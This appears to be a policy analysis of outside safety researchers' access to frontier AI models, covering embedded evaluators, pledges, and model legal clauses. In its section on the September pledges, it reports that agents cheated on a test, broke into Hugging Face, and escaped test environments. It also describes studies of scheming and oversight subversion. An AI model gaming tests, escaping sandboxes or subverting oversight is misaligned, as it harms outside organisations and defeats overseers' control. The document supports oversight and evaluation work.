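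Both programmes now control which filters apply to a model more than which model a researcher gets. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, but has different safeguards. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. A safety group that does no work on cybersecurity or biology would therefore gain little from either programme. Fable may also limit work on AI research, but neither programme provides an exemption for it. In April and May, by contrast, Glasswing's partners could use a general-purpose model that no one else outside Anthropic could buy. None of these programmes includes the internal models that Anthropic's staff have used since August.

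### Nardo's proposals

In a sequel to the post on model access, Nardo sets out possible ways to close the gap but considers none of them great, mostly because companies could easily reverse them. Currently, an employee who wants to give an outsider special access has to arrange it case by case. Nardo expects these negotiations to become prohibitive when AI progress is fastest, since even a few months' delay could then matter a great deal.

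Glasswing supports this worry. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was the newest Mythos model for about as long, until Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June.

Nardo suggests pressing each company to adopt and publish a policy on outside access. The company could change the policy at any time, but not silently. Outside groups could then see when their access was getting worse and ask the company to change a particular line. New models might come under the policy automatically, so groups wouldn't have to renegotiate for each one. Companies could also coordinate, with each giving METR its best internal models to help METR audit the others.

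The weakness of a published policy is that it has to look impartial. Nardo would like access to go to organisations "trying to make the future go well", but no company could publicly defend how it applied that test. A company might instead choose a narrower rule, such as access only for accredited auditors, and stick to it. Still, at least one company has already published an access policy with fairly objective criteria, the Cyber Verification Program.

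A governance researcher could also draft the policy as a compromise, after asking outside groups what they need and company employees what they would tolerate. This would take one person a modest amount of time and give sympathetic employees a document to discuss with their security and legal teams. However, if the researcher asked for too little, the draft could become the starting point for negotiation and leave outside groups with less than the company would have given them. The researcher could reduce this risk by leaving the amount blank while specifying the unit, the model and the date access begins.

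Nardo also considers an organisation that would negotiate for many groups at once. It would know each company's rules and whom to call, and could hire security consultants for groups that needed them. Companies would deal with one professional negotiator, and independent researchers without contacts could seek access through it. But most special access so far has come through personal relationships held by the groups' own staff. The organisation would also need capable people who have other important work to do. Nardo thinks it may not be needed yet. The argument for it gets stronger as model generations get shorter, because a standing agreement could cover each new model without fresh talks.

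Outside groups could also trade their research for access. They build benchmarks and safety techniques that companies want, and usually give them away. In the extreme version of this proposal, they would keep this work secret and trade it for model access once the gap had become large. Nardo calls this version pretty terrible. A group that overestimated the value of its work might get nothing, leaving a useful safety tool unused. Companies also couldn't judge the value of a tool they hadn't seen, and the plan would fail if some groups kept publishing.

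In the milder version, groups would keep collaborating with companies but ask for access that covers their whole organisation, including projects the company didn't commission. METR already does something like this when it uses company tokens for its own engineering. The milder version sacrifices little and risks no safety work. It would be least useful to groups that companies have no reason to please, such as one looking for evidence that a company is being reckless. Nardo thinks the most durable bargaining tool would be a data centre that outsiders own and companies want to rent.

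Senior company employees told Nardo that the best thing outside groups could do was improve their security in advance. Nardo ranks this low because the obstacles keep changing, and better security would not have got a safety group into Glasswing. Nardo also complained that it was unclear what security companies wanted. The October programme partly addresses that complaint, because even the Defense tier lists specific requirements, and from 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived access keys. Groups that meet the higher tiers' requirements, such as background checks and organisation-controlled devices, would at least remove one reason for refusal.

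### Two pledges that didn't last

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had already secured to this work. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. According to these people, OpenAI never told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a little at first and most of it in the last year. Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

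The pledge's wording made this outcome easier. OpenAI gave no schedule and named no one outside the company to check delivery. It also fixed the amount in mid-2023, so the pledge would have shrunk as a share of its compute even if OpenAI had kept it. If OpenAI's compute had only doubled every year, the original 20% would have been 2.5% of the total by mid-2026. The team was inside the company and led by a co-founder. An outside group whose requests were refused would have had less influence over the decision and might not have known how much compute the company had.

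Anthropic made a more specific pledge and later withdrew it openly. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Publishing the policy let outsiders see exactly what had changed but not prevent it.

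Companies would give up less by guaranteeing a share than by keeping either pledge. A company that paused could fall behind its competitors, and 20% is a very large part of any company's compute. In Gan's model, moving 1% of total compute from capability research to outside researchers delays the end of development by about three days. Companies also tend to keep programmes that serve their own interests. Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months, and the newest Mythos model's list price is about a third of what Anthropic set for the first. Safety groups that criticise a company can't count on the same treatment, and a company short of chips would see even a 1% share as a large sacrifice.

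Developers can also deliver less than they promise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but the pilot programme looks much more restrictive, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026).

Governments can interrupt access too. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June because the export controls barred foreign nationals and the company couldn't check nationality in real time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating for its international partners. A British safety group with a promised share of Mythos 5 might have waited longer to regain access than an American one.

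### What would make a promise hold

A company would first have to publish a promise precise enough for others to tell whether it had been broken. Anthropic's offer to the US government in *Redeploying Fable 5* does not yet meet that standard. The company said it would "provide a significant compute allocation to support government testing and research", which is the closest any developer has come to reserving capacity for a safety institute, but it gave no amount, unit, model or date. Either 0.1% or 5% of its compute would fit the wording. By comparison, Glasswing had a dollar ceiling, a named model and a price, so a partner could at least compare its own credits with the total.

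Regular reports would also help. For Glasswing, Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned, and it has since published counts of the flaws its partners found. A company that reserved capacity for safety groups could publish how many agent-hours it promised, how many it delivered and on which model, and the reasons for any shortfall. Recipients could then cite those figures if the company cut their allocation.

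An outside auditor could check information that recipients can't see, such as which model the company's own staff were using. The commitment would have to guarantee the auditor access to those records for its whole term, or the company could later narrow the audit's scope. METR's review of Anthropic was supposed to verify how much compute went to safety, but that item was dropped partway through. Even a complete audit could only show that a company had broken its commitment, not force it to comply.

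Outside groups could enforce a contract themselves. Companies already sign contracts that reserve computing capacity for customers, with fixed prices, notice periods and compensation for missed service. A safety group could ask for the same terms, plus freedom to publish criticism and a short list of reasons the company could end the agreement. Under the Cyber Verification Program, by contrast, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

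In common-law countries such as the US and the UK, a promise is generally easier to enforce when the other side gives something in return. A safety group could pay a discounted price for the capacity, or commit to running certain tests for the company. This is a practical reason to prefer Nardo's milder trade to a pure gift.

Compensation is harder to design. If a company withheld an unreleased model, a refund would not let the group do the research, because no one else sells that model. The contract could instead require the company to provide its best available model and enough extra agent-hours to compensate. Nardo worries that companies might break contracts for computing anyway, and a small nonprofit would struggle to pay for a lawsuit against one of them. A large funder or a safety institute could sign on behalf of many groups, with more money for lawyers and more to offer in exchange.

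A contract could also set terms for export-control orders. For example, missed agent-hours could carry over until access returns, and researchers the order doesn't cover could keep working if the company can verify their identities.

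## Outside researchers working inside developers

Outside researchers could also get access to a developer's best models by working inside the company. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has proposed that AI companies create a class of pseudo-employees, who would have staff-level access but own no equity and stay fairly separate from the company. Nardo lists this idea among the ways to close the model access gap, and envisions giving them a company laptop and access to the offices, internal messaging system and internal models.

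Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to host small teams of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with some of the access its staff have. The terms partly resemble these proposals. But the evaluators' job is to check the company's models and safety practices, so their agreements don't necessarily let them use the company's agents for their own research.

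### How pseudo-employees would work

The main attraction of Greenblatt's idea is security. An outside group that uses an unreleased model from its own office needs credentials that a thief could copy, and the company can't easily tell how well the group protects them. A pseudo-employee would work on the company's hardware, where the company can apply the same controls it applies to staff. Nardo expects that security teams might still object, but that their objections could be overcome.

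Pseudo-employees could start using a new model when staff do. They could also test ideas on the company's real training system, as Anthropic did when it tried one of its agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4.

Nardo expects companies to demand aggressive non-disclosure agreements in return. These would matter little to a researcher who builds a better monitor, since she could probably publish the method without describing the company's models. They would be a much bigger problem for a forecaster whose conclusions depend on how capable the unreleased models are.

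A person could probably be a pseudo-employee of only one company, because no developer would want someone who had seen its training methods to move to a competitor soon afterward. A group that wanted to compare three developers would therefore need different staff at each, and their agreements would probably stop them from sharing what they learned with each other.

Nardo also suggests limiting the number of places to perhaps 5% of the workforce. That would be 250 people at Anthropic, which has about 5,000 employees, although Nardo writes "a hundred or so". Anthropic ran about 30,000 research and engineering agents in August, or six per employee. At that ratio, 100 pseudo-employees would have 600 agents and 250 would have 1,500, compared with 300 for a 1% share of all the agents. The ratio for researchers is probably higher, because many Anthropic employees don't do research.

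An outside researcher who gets capacity by working inside a developer can also direct it, which matters because outside groups have too few people to check what agents produce. However, the rest of the researcher's group gets none of this capacity. If a ten-person nonprofit had one member inside Anthropic, the other nine would still be working with public models.

### The September pledges

Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In July, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped from test environments and got into outside organisations' real systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

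Two METR employees and Greenblatt investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in the end. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Their report described the agents' judgment and reliability as significantly worse than those of human researchers, and Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output often left out key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. So embedded evaluators could make use of a lot of agent time, but they also need enough days to check the agents' work.

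On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days later, urges developers to start immediately with three areas: how they monitor their internal agents, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether their models are aligned. It calls for continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way for evaluators to escalate problems. GovAI wants evaluators to have deep access so that they can assess risk, and none of the three areas involves giving them capacity for other research.

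Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they agreed to bring in independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a signatory that never admitted an evaluator would only be breaking a public promise to the president.

The accord also commits OpenAI to less than Altman had promised. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing its commitment as independent assessments of its safety controls. A short audit of a single control might meet that description. thezvi thinks it plausible that OpenAI's programme satisfies the accord, but notes that OpenAI's announcement cites the accord and does not mention Altman's pledge.

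### METR and other evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. The company explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this information and then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

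Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

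Anthropic is developing three tiers for outside evaluators, and METR is the only evaluator so far in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public. The top tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

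SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Anthropic is also working on an arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, for model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. It is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

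Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Nardo cites the same precedent for pseudo-employees. But bank examiners work for an authority with legal powers, and a bank can't choose or remove them, whereas METR has access only as long as Anthropic wants it to.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 16 November that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes these as pilots. The table compares them with Anthropic's arrangements.

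| Evaluator and host | What it examines | People and time | Models, tools and compute | Freedom to choose questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, from October | Internal systems, much as risk staff have | Broad, within risk assessment |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Not reported | Limited information | Narrow |
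| Faculty at Anthropic | Capabilities, attacks on models, intended behaviour | Not reported | Early stage, funded by Anthropic | Not settled |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly subvert oversight | Six people, four months | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with tools and compute | Tests of four set claims |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Not reported | Saved versions of the model, training records, monitoring records | Sets priorities within that run |
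| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, from early December | A handful of models, compute paid by OpenAI, some of its own tools | Within the agreed scope |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Not reported | Its own analysis platform on OpenAI's models | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether deliberate testing can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says this builds on earlier joint work, including tests of OpenAI's training against scheming (a model hiding its real aims).

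METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and search for problems that OpenAI's tests missed. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its post that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have also tentatively agreed on a wider test of OpenAI's monitors but have not settled its scope.

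Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the most detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, Transluce staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the compute and supplies devices and a workspace. The two plan a longer assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models.

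Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, has the least clearly defined role. Its researchers will monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and help improve alignment. This work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of its findings. Its work is the closest of the four to ordinary safety research, but thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

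### Who controls what evaluators publish

The companies and evaluators disagreed about publication before any of these agreements. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Agreeing on publication is difficult because a fact that a company considers a trade secret can also be evidence about risk.

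METR published its review of the speed-up in Anthropic's research three weeks after the October announcement. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. The review includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see how much they have to take on trust.

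The terms of that review let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The terms announced in October for METR's embedded team seem to restrict Anthropic more, since it may require only narrowly defined redactions and can't veto findings on risks, incidents or practices. METR's access for the review began in mid-August, so the review may have followed older terms. METR's first report as an embedded evaluator will be a better test of the new ones.

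OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an employee said that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo might establish this from the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

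Transluce has accepted a stricter limit and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the models outsiders know least about. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will get the full report, and Transluce can complain directly to the committee about access or redactions. This gives the committee a source of information independent of OpenAI's managers, but the public has to rely on the committee to act.

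### Independence and money

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets this standard better than Faculty does. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it has a commercial relationship to protect. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

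Unpaid evaluators still work on the company's terms. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but a company could use it to keep out its best-informed critics.

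The Information has reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that OpenAI might still want to buy has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Critics immediately said that OpenAI's programme fell short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Huo that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages. She said employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

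Apollo may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Anthropic, by contrast, has encouraged its staff to talk to METR. An employee worried about a safety failure would find it much easier to tell an outsider under Anthropic's terms.

thezvi adds that none of the four assessments covers what he sees as the main job of an embedded evaluator, which is to check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, using the Hugging Face attack as its example, but the first phase leaves this out.

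Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the programme a retreat. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI ostensibly fired the three for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. They have a grievance against the company, but they also knew how it dealt with evaluators. Whether or not the firings were justified, they may make remaining staff more cautious about what they tell assessors.

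OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

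The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. The lack of standards would explain why OpenAI began cautiously, but not why Altman promised more two months earlier. Still, the pilots improve on the Hugging Face inquiry, in which three people had six days on site, or at most 18 working days in total. Six people from Apollo will have around 500 working days over four months.

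### Examining the company or using its agents

The agreements announced so far give outsiders the access, model use and compute they need to carry out a study, but none lets them direct a developer's agents at research of their own choosing. OpenAI will supply Apollo and Transluce with compute for independent testing, and Transluce may run some of its own tools and tests on the models available to it. But Transluce couldn't, for instance, use spare compute to have OpenAI's agents build a monitor for another company's models.

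METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest. If the six METR staff have roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk teams, they can probably use internal Claude models to search logs, write code and analyse data, which could amount to a lot of agent work. However, Anthropic granted this access so that METR could assess Anthropic, and it has not announced any amount of agent time that METR can count on or use for other projects. Companies also give METR tokens, some of which its engineers use to work on METR's own software. This is a better precedent for access that outside researchers can use for their own work, though it is much less formal.

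A developer could turn a placement into a small guaranteed share by changing a few terms. It would have to promise each researcher a minimum number of agent-hours for projects that the researcher or their organisation chooses. The agreement would also have to specify who owns the results and when the researcher can take them outside the company. OpenAI, for example, bans publishing results about internal-only models. If a similar rule covered anything researchers produced with such a model, a group could do months of good work and be unable to share it.

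Placements would help most with work on training methods, where researchers need the developer's systems and want the developer to adopt their findings. A group that studies how to verify a slowdown in AI development, or looks for evidence that a company is being reckless, would be uncomfortable working on that company's laptops, because the company could presumably see what the group's agents were doing. Placements also wouldn't remove the problem of government restrictions, since an export-control order like the one in June, which barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, would probably apply to foreign researchers inside the company too.

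Giving evaluators agent time for their own projects would also create a conflict of interest. If six people each used $2,400 worth of agent time a day, the median for OpenAI's own researchers in October, they would use $3.6 million worth a year at list prices, assuming 250 working days. That is nearly three-quarters of the rough guess of $5 million for METR's whole annual budget. An evaluator receiving that much from a company would have a strong reason not to upset it. A fixed term that the company couldn't shorten after a critical report would reduce the pressure, though the evaluator would still have to think about renewal. Giving the agent time to researchers who don't evaluate that company would be safer.

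## Legal duties and licence conditions

Legislators could pass a law requiring every large developer to provide research capacity to outsiders. They could also make this a licence condition, so that a company that broke it risked losing permission to train or use its models. A government that buys AI services could write the requirement into its purchase contracts, and thezvi points out in *The Once And Future Fable #4* that US purchasing rules also reach subcontractors.

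No government is known to require AI companies to reserve research capacity for outside safety researchers. But the EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to give data to vetted researchers, which is a precedent for compelling companies to serve outside researchers.

### An example of a binding clause

The clause below is an invented example. It specifies which companies owe the duty, when the duty starts, how much capacity they must provide and on which models, what they can charge, who can use the capacity, and what happens if they don't provide it.

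> (1) This section applies to any company that develops AI models and, together with its affiliates, spent more than $1 billion on computing in its last financial year. (2) The duty begins on the day the company first uses a model in its own AI research, other than to test that model. (3) Each quarter, the company must supply approved researchers with active agent-hours equal to 1% of those its own research and engineering agents worked in the previous quarter. These hours, valued at cost, must come to at least 0.01% of the company's audited compute expense. (4) Approved researchers may use any model that the company's research agents use, at the same speed and with the same safeguards. (5) The company may charge no more than the cost of the chips, electricity and staff that serve the researchers' requests. (6) The regulator approves researchers. The company may refuse an approved researcher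 only if it satisfies the regulator that the person or group poses a specific security risk. (7) A company that falls short must supply twice the missing hours in the next quarter. For a deliberate or repeated shortfall, the regulator may fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue.

Anthropic's share under paragraph 3 would be the 526,000 active hours a year calculated earlier, worth $2.1 million at $4 an hour. The spending floor would be about the same, at $2.2 million, so the company couldn't shrink the share much by reclassifying its agents.

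Other paragraphs are easier to get round.

| Paragraph | How a company could avoid it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coverage | Move research to a partner that it doesn't formally control | Include any company that shares its unreleased models |
| 4. Models | Say that its best model only advises staff and is not a research agent | Include any model that plans experiments or writes research code |
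| 4. Safeguards | Apply strict filters to everyone, then exempt staff one by one | Give approved researchers the same exemptions |
| 5. Price | Add the cost of security teams and lawyers to the bill | Cap the price at a fraction of the public list price |
| 6. Approval | Call every critic a security risk | Set a deadline for the regulator's decision and keep access open until then |

The trigger in paragraph 2 matters most, because if the duty began when a company released a model, outside groups would get nothing while the model was used only internally. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from mid-2026, the public still couldn't use it four months after internal use began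 on 24 February. A law that applies once a company puts a model "on the market" might never cover one the company keeps for itself.

Paragraph 2 avoids that problem but exempts testing, and a company could describe months of ordinary use as a test. Legislators could limit the exemption to 14 days. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before using it to research the next one's capabilities, although it treats the wait as an experiment.

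The size of the fine matters too. California's frontier AI law caps penalties at $1 million per violation. If each missed quarter counted as one violation, a developer that gave outsiders nothing would pay at most $4 million a year, which is trivial for a company that spends $22 billion on computing. The 3% in the example is the EU AI Act's ceiling for developers of general-purpose models, so a company with $50 billion in revenue would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion.

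Even a large fine could arrive too late, because a court case can take years and Gan's model suggests that safety research is worth more when it happens early. Paragraph 7 therefore starts with replacement hours, which a regulator could order within weeks. The replacement hours would probably run on a better model than the missing ones, but a group that had let its staff go in the meantime couldn't use them.

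In the US, a company could challenge the clause as a taking of its property without just compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. A price that covers the company's costs weakens this argument, though the company would reply that the hours are worth far more than they cost when chips are scarce. It could also argue that the condition has too little to do with the harm its models might cause. American courts require conditions on building permits to relate to the harm the project would cause and to be roughly proportionate to it.

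The government's case would be stronger if it announced the condition in advance. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker had no takings claim over trade secrets it submitted to regulators when it knew how the regulators could use them. A developer that trained a model after the clause became law would be in a similar position. The comparison isn't exact, because Monsanto handed over data once, while a developer would have to provide a service every quarter.

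### The EU's rules for evaluators

The nearest existing rules are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers choose whether to sign it, and those that do can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3 covers the teams that evaluate a model for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. A developer has to give these teams four things:

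- enough access to the model, including its internal signals and versions with fewer safeguards where appropriate
- information about the model, such as its specifications and training data
- enough time, which for most tasks means at least 20 business days
- resources, including compute, engineering support and staff.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. Appropriate access can follow best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative.

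Charnock and colleagues suggest a level of access for each of these standards. At the first, evaluators can only send the model requests and read its answers. At the second, they also see some internal signals and substantial information about the model. At the third, they can examine the model fully and fine-tune it. A developer might offer the first level for a minor update and the third for a large increase in capabilities. The levels cover how deeply an evaluator can examine a model but not how much agent time a developer should provide.

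In practice, some outside evaluators have also had less than the 20 days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released a few months after the Commission published the Code.

The Code also lets a signatory skip outside evaluation if its new model is similar enough to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception would be easy to abuse because the developer judges who is qualified.

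Once a model is on the market, the Code comes closer to a general duty towards outside researchers. Signatories must then give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and they may not train on the evaluators' test runs without permission. Rules for a guaranteed share could copy these terms. But the access is for finding risks in that model, and it doesn't cover models the company never releases.

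### Does "resources" include using the model?

Nardo reads the Code's word "resources" as requiring developers to let outside evaluators use their models as well as study them. When a commenter on *Model access for third-parties* mentioned that OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards to test before release, Nardo replied that this might only mean access to study it.

There is a reasonable case for Nardo's reading. Evaluators now use agents to write test code, run experiments and read logs, so a stronger agent lets them get more done in 20 days. If the developer's best internal model would make an evaluator twice as fast, withholding it has the same effect as cutting the evaluator's time from 20 days to 10. The Code also lists compute among the resources, and agents need inference compute to run.

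However, the Code lists these resources as things a team needs to carry out an evaluation, so "compute" most naturally means enough chips to run the tests, including long and repeated ones. A developer could provide that, add some credits for a public model, and reasonably claim to have met its duty. The Code's list doesn't entitle evaluators to a better model than the one they are testing, or to keep using any model after they finish.

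Nardo's reading therefore covers only the evaluation itself. METR could cite it to request a new model's help in writing the tests for that model, but not to use the model for an unrelated forecasting project. A university group that studies training methods and does no evaluations would get nothing. The Code also sets no amount, so even a developer that accepted Nardo's reading could offer very little.

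The Commission could settle the narrower question without new legislation by publishing guidance that adequate resources for external evaluators include any model the developer's own evaluation staff use for the same work. The guidance would give outside groups a precedent for a wider duty.

### Disclosure laws in the United States

US state laws are further from guaranteeing outside researchers a share of capacity. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal model use. A developer must state in each model report how far outside evaluators were involved, but it can comply by disclosing that none were.

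New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has much the same structure. Neither law gives outside researchers a right to use or study a model. Illinois's frontier AI law needs to be checked for such a right too, because an audit clause would let an auditor inspect the company but wouldn't by itself let a safety group run its agents on the company's models.

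A federal version would probably not change this. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would make the approach of SB 53 and RAISE national, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. The bill covers public safety frameworks and reports on models, incidents and the risks of internal use.

Disclosure could still help regulators set a guaranteed share, because they can't calculate 1% of a company's research agents without reliable figures on those agents. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, find that current reporting rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or don't specify what companies have to report. They suggest standard reports to governments and outside auditors. One useful figure would be how a company divides its research spending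 among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems. They want this figure to estimate whether AI progress could suddenly accelerate, but a regulator could also use it to set the share.

### Rules that would give the public the same models

Some writers would require companies to release the models they use, which would avoid having to set a share for outside researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, proposes an equal-access mandate under which the public could use any model that any employee can access, through an API (an interface that lets other software call the model). He wants to prevent a company from speeding up AI research in secret, let the public see what the models do, and stop one company from gaining too much power.

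Jacob Brinton proposes a rule that companies may use only publicly released models for their internal research. He thinks the gap between internal and public models makes the AI race worse and leaves the public uninformed. He concedes that the rule wouldn't slow AI progress enough by itself, but likes that it is clear, protects the companies' revenue and would let the US keep its lead over China.

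Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a different kind of limit on 30 November, in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models. An expert agency could extend the wait. Patel responded two days later with an amendment that would put the model in public use during the wait.

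| Rule | When a company may use a new model to develop the next one | Must the public have the model first? |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Once the public can use it | Yes, before any employee has access |
| Brinton | Once the company has released it | Yes |
| Patel | After at least 90 days of public use | Yes |
| Amodei | After 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides | No |
| Anthropic's current practice | After 14 days | No |

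Kokotajlo's rule is the hardest to apply as worded, because a company couldn't let its own staff test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it to the public. An exception for testing would solve that but would bring back the problem in paragraph 2 of the example clause. Brinton's and Patel's rules would let a company test an unreleased model as long as it didn't use the model for research.

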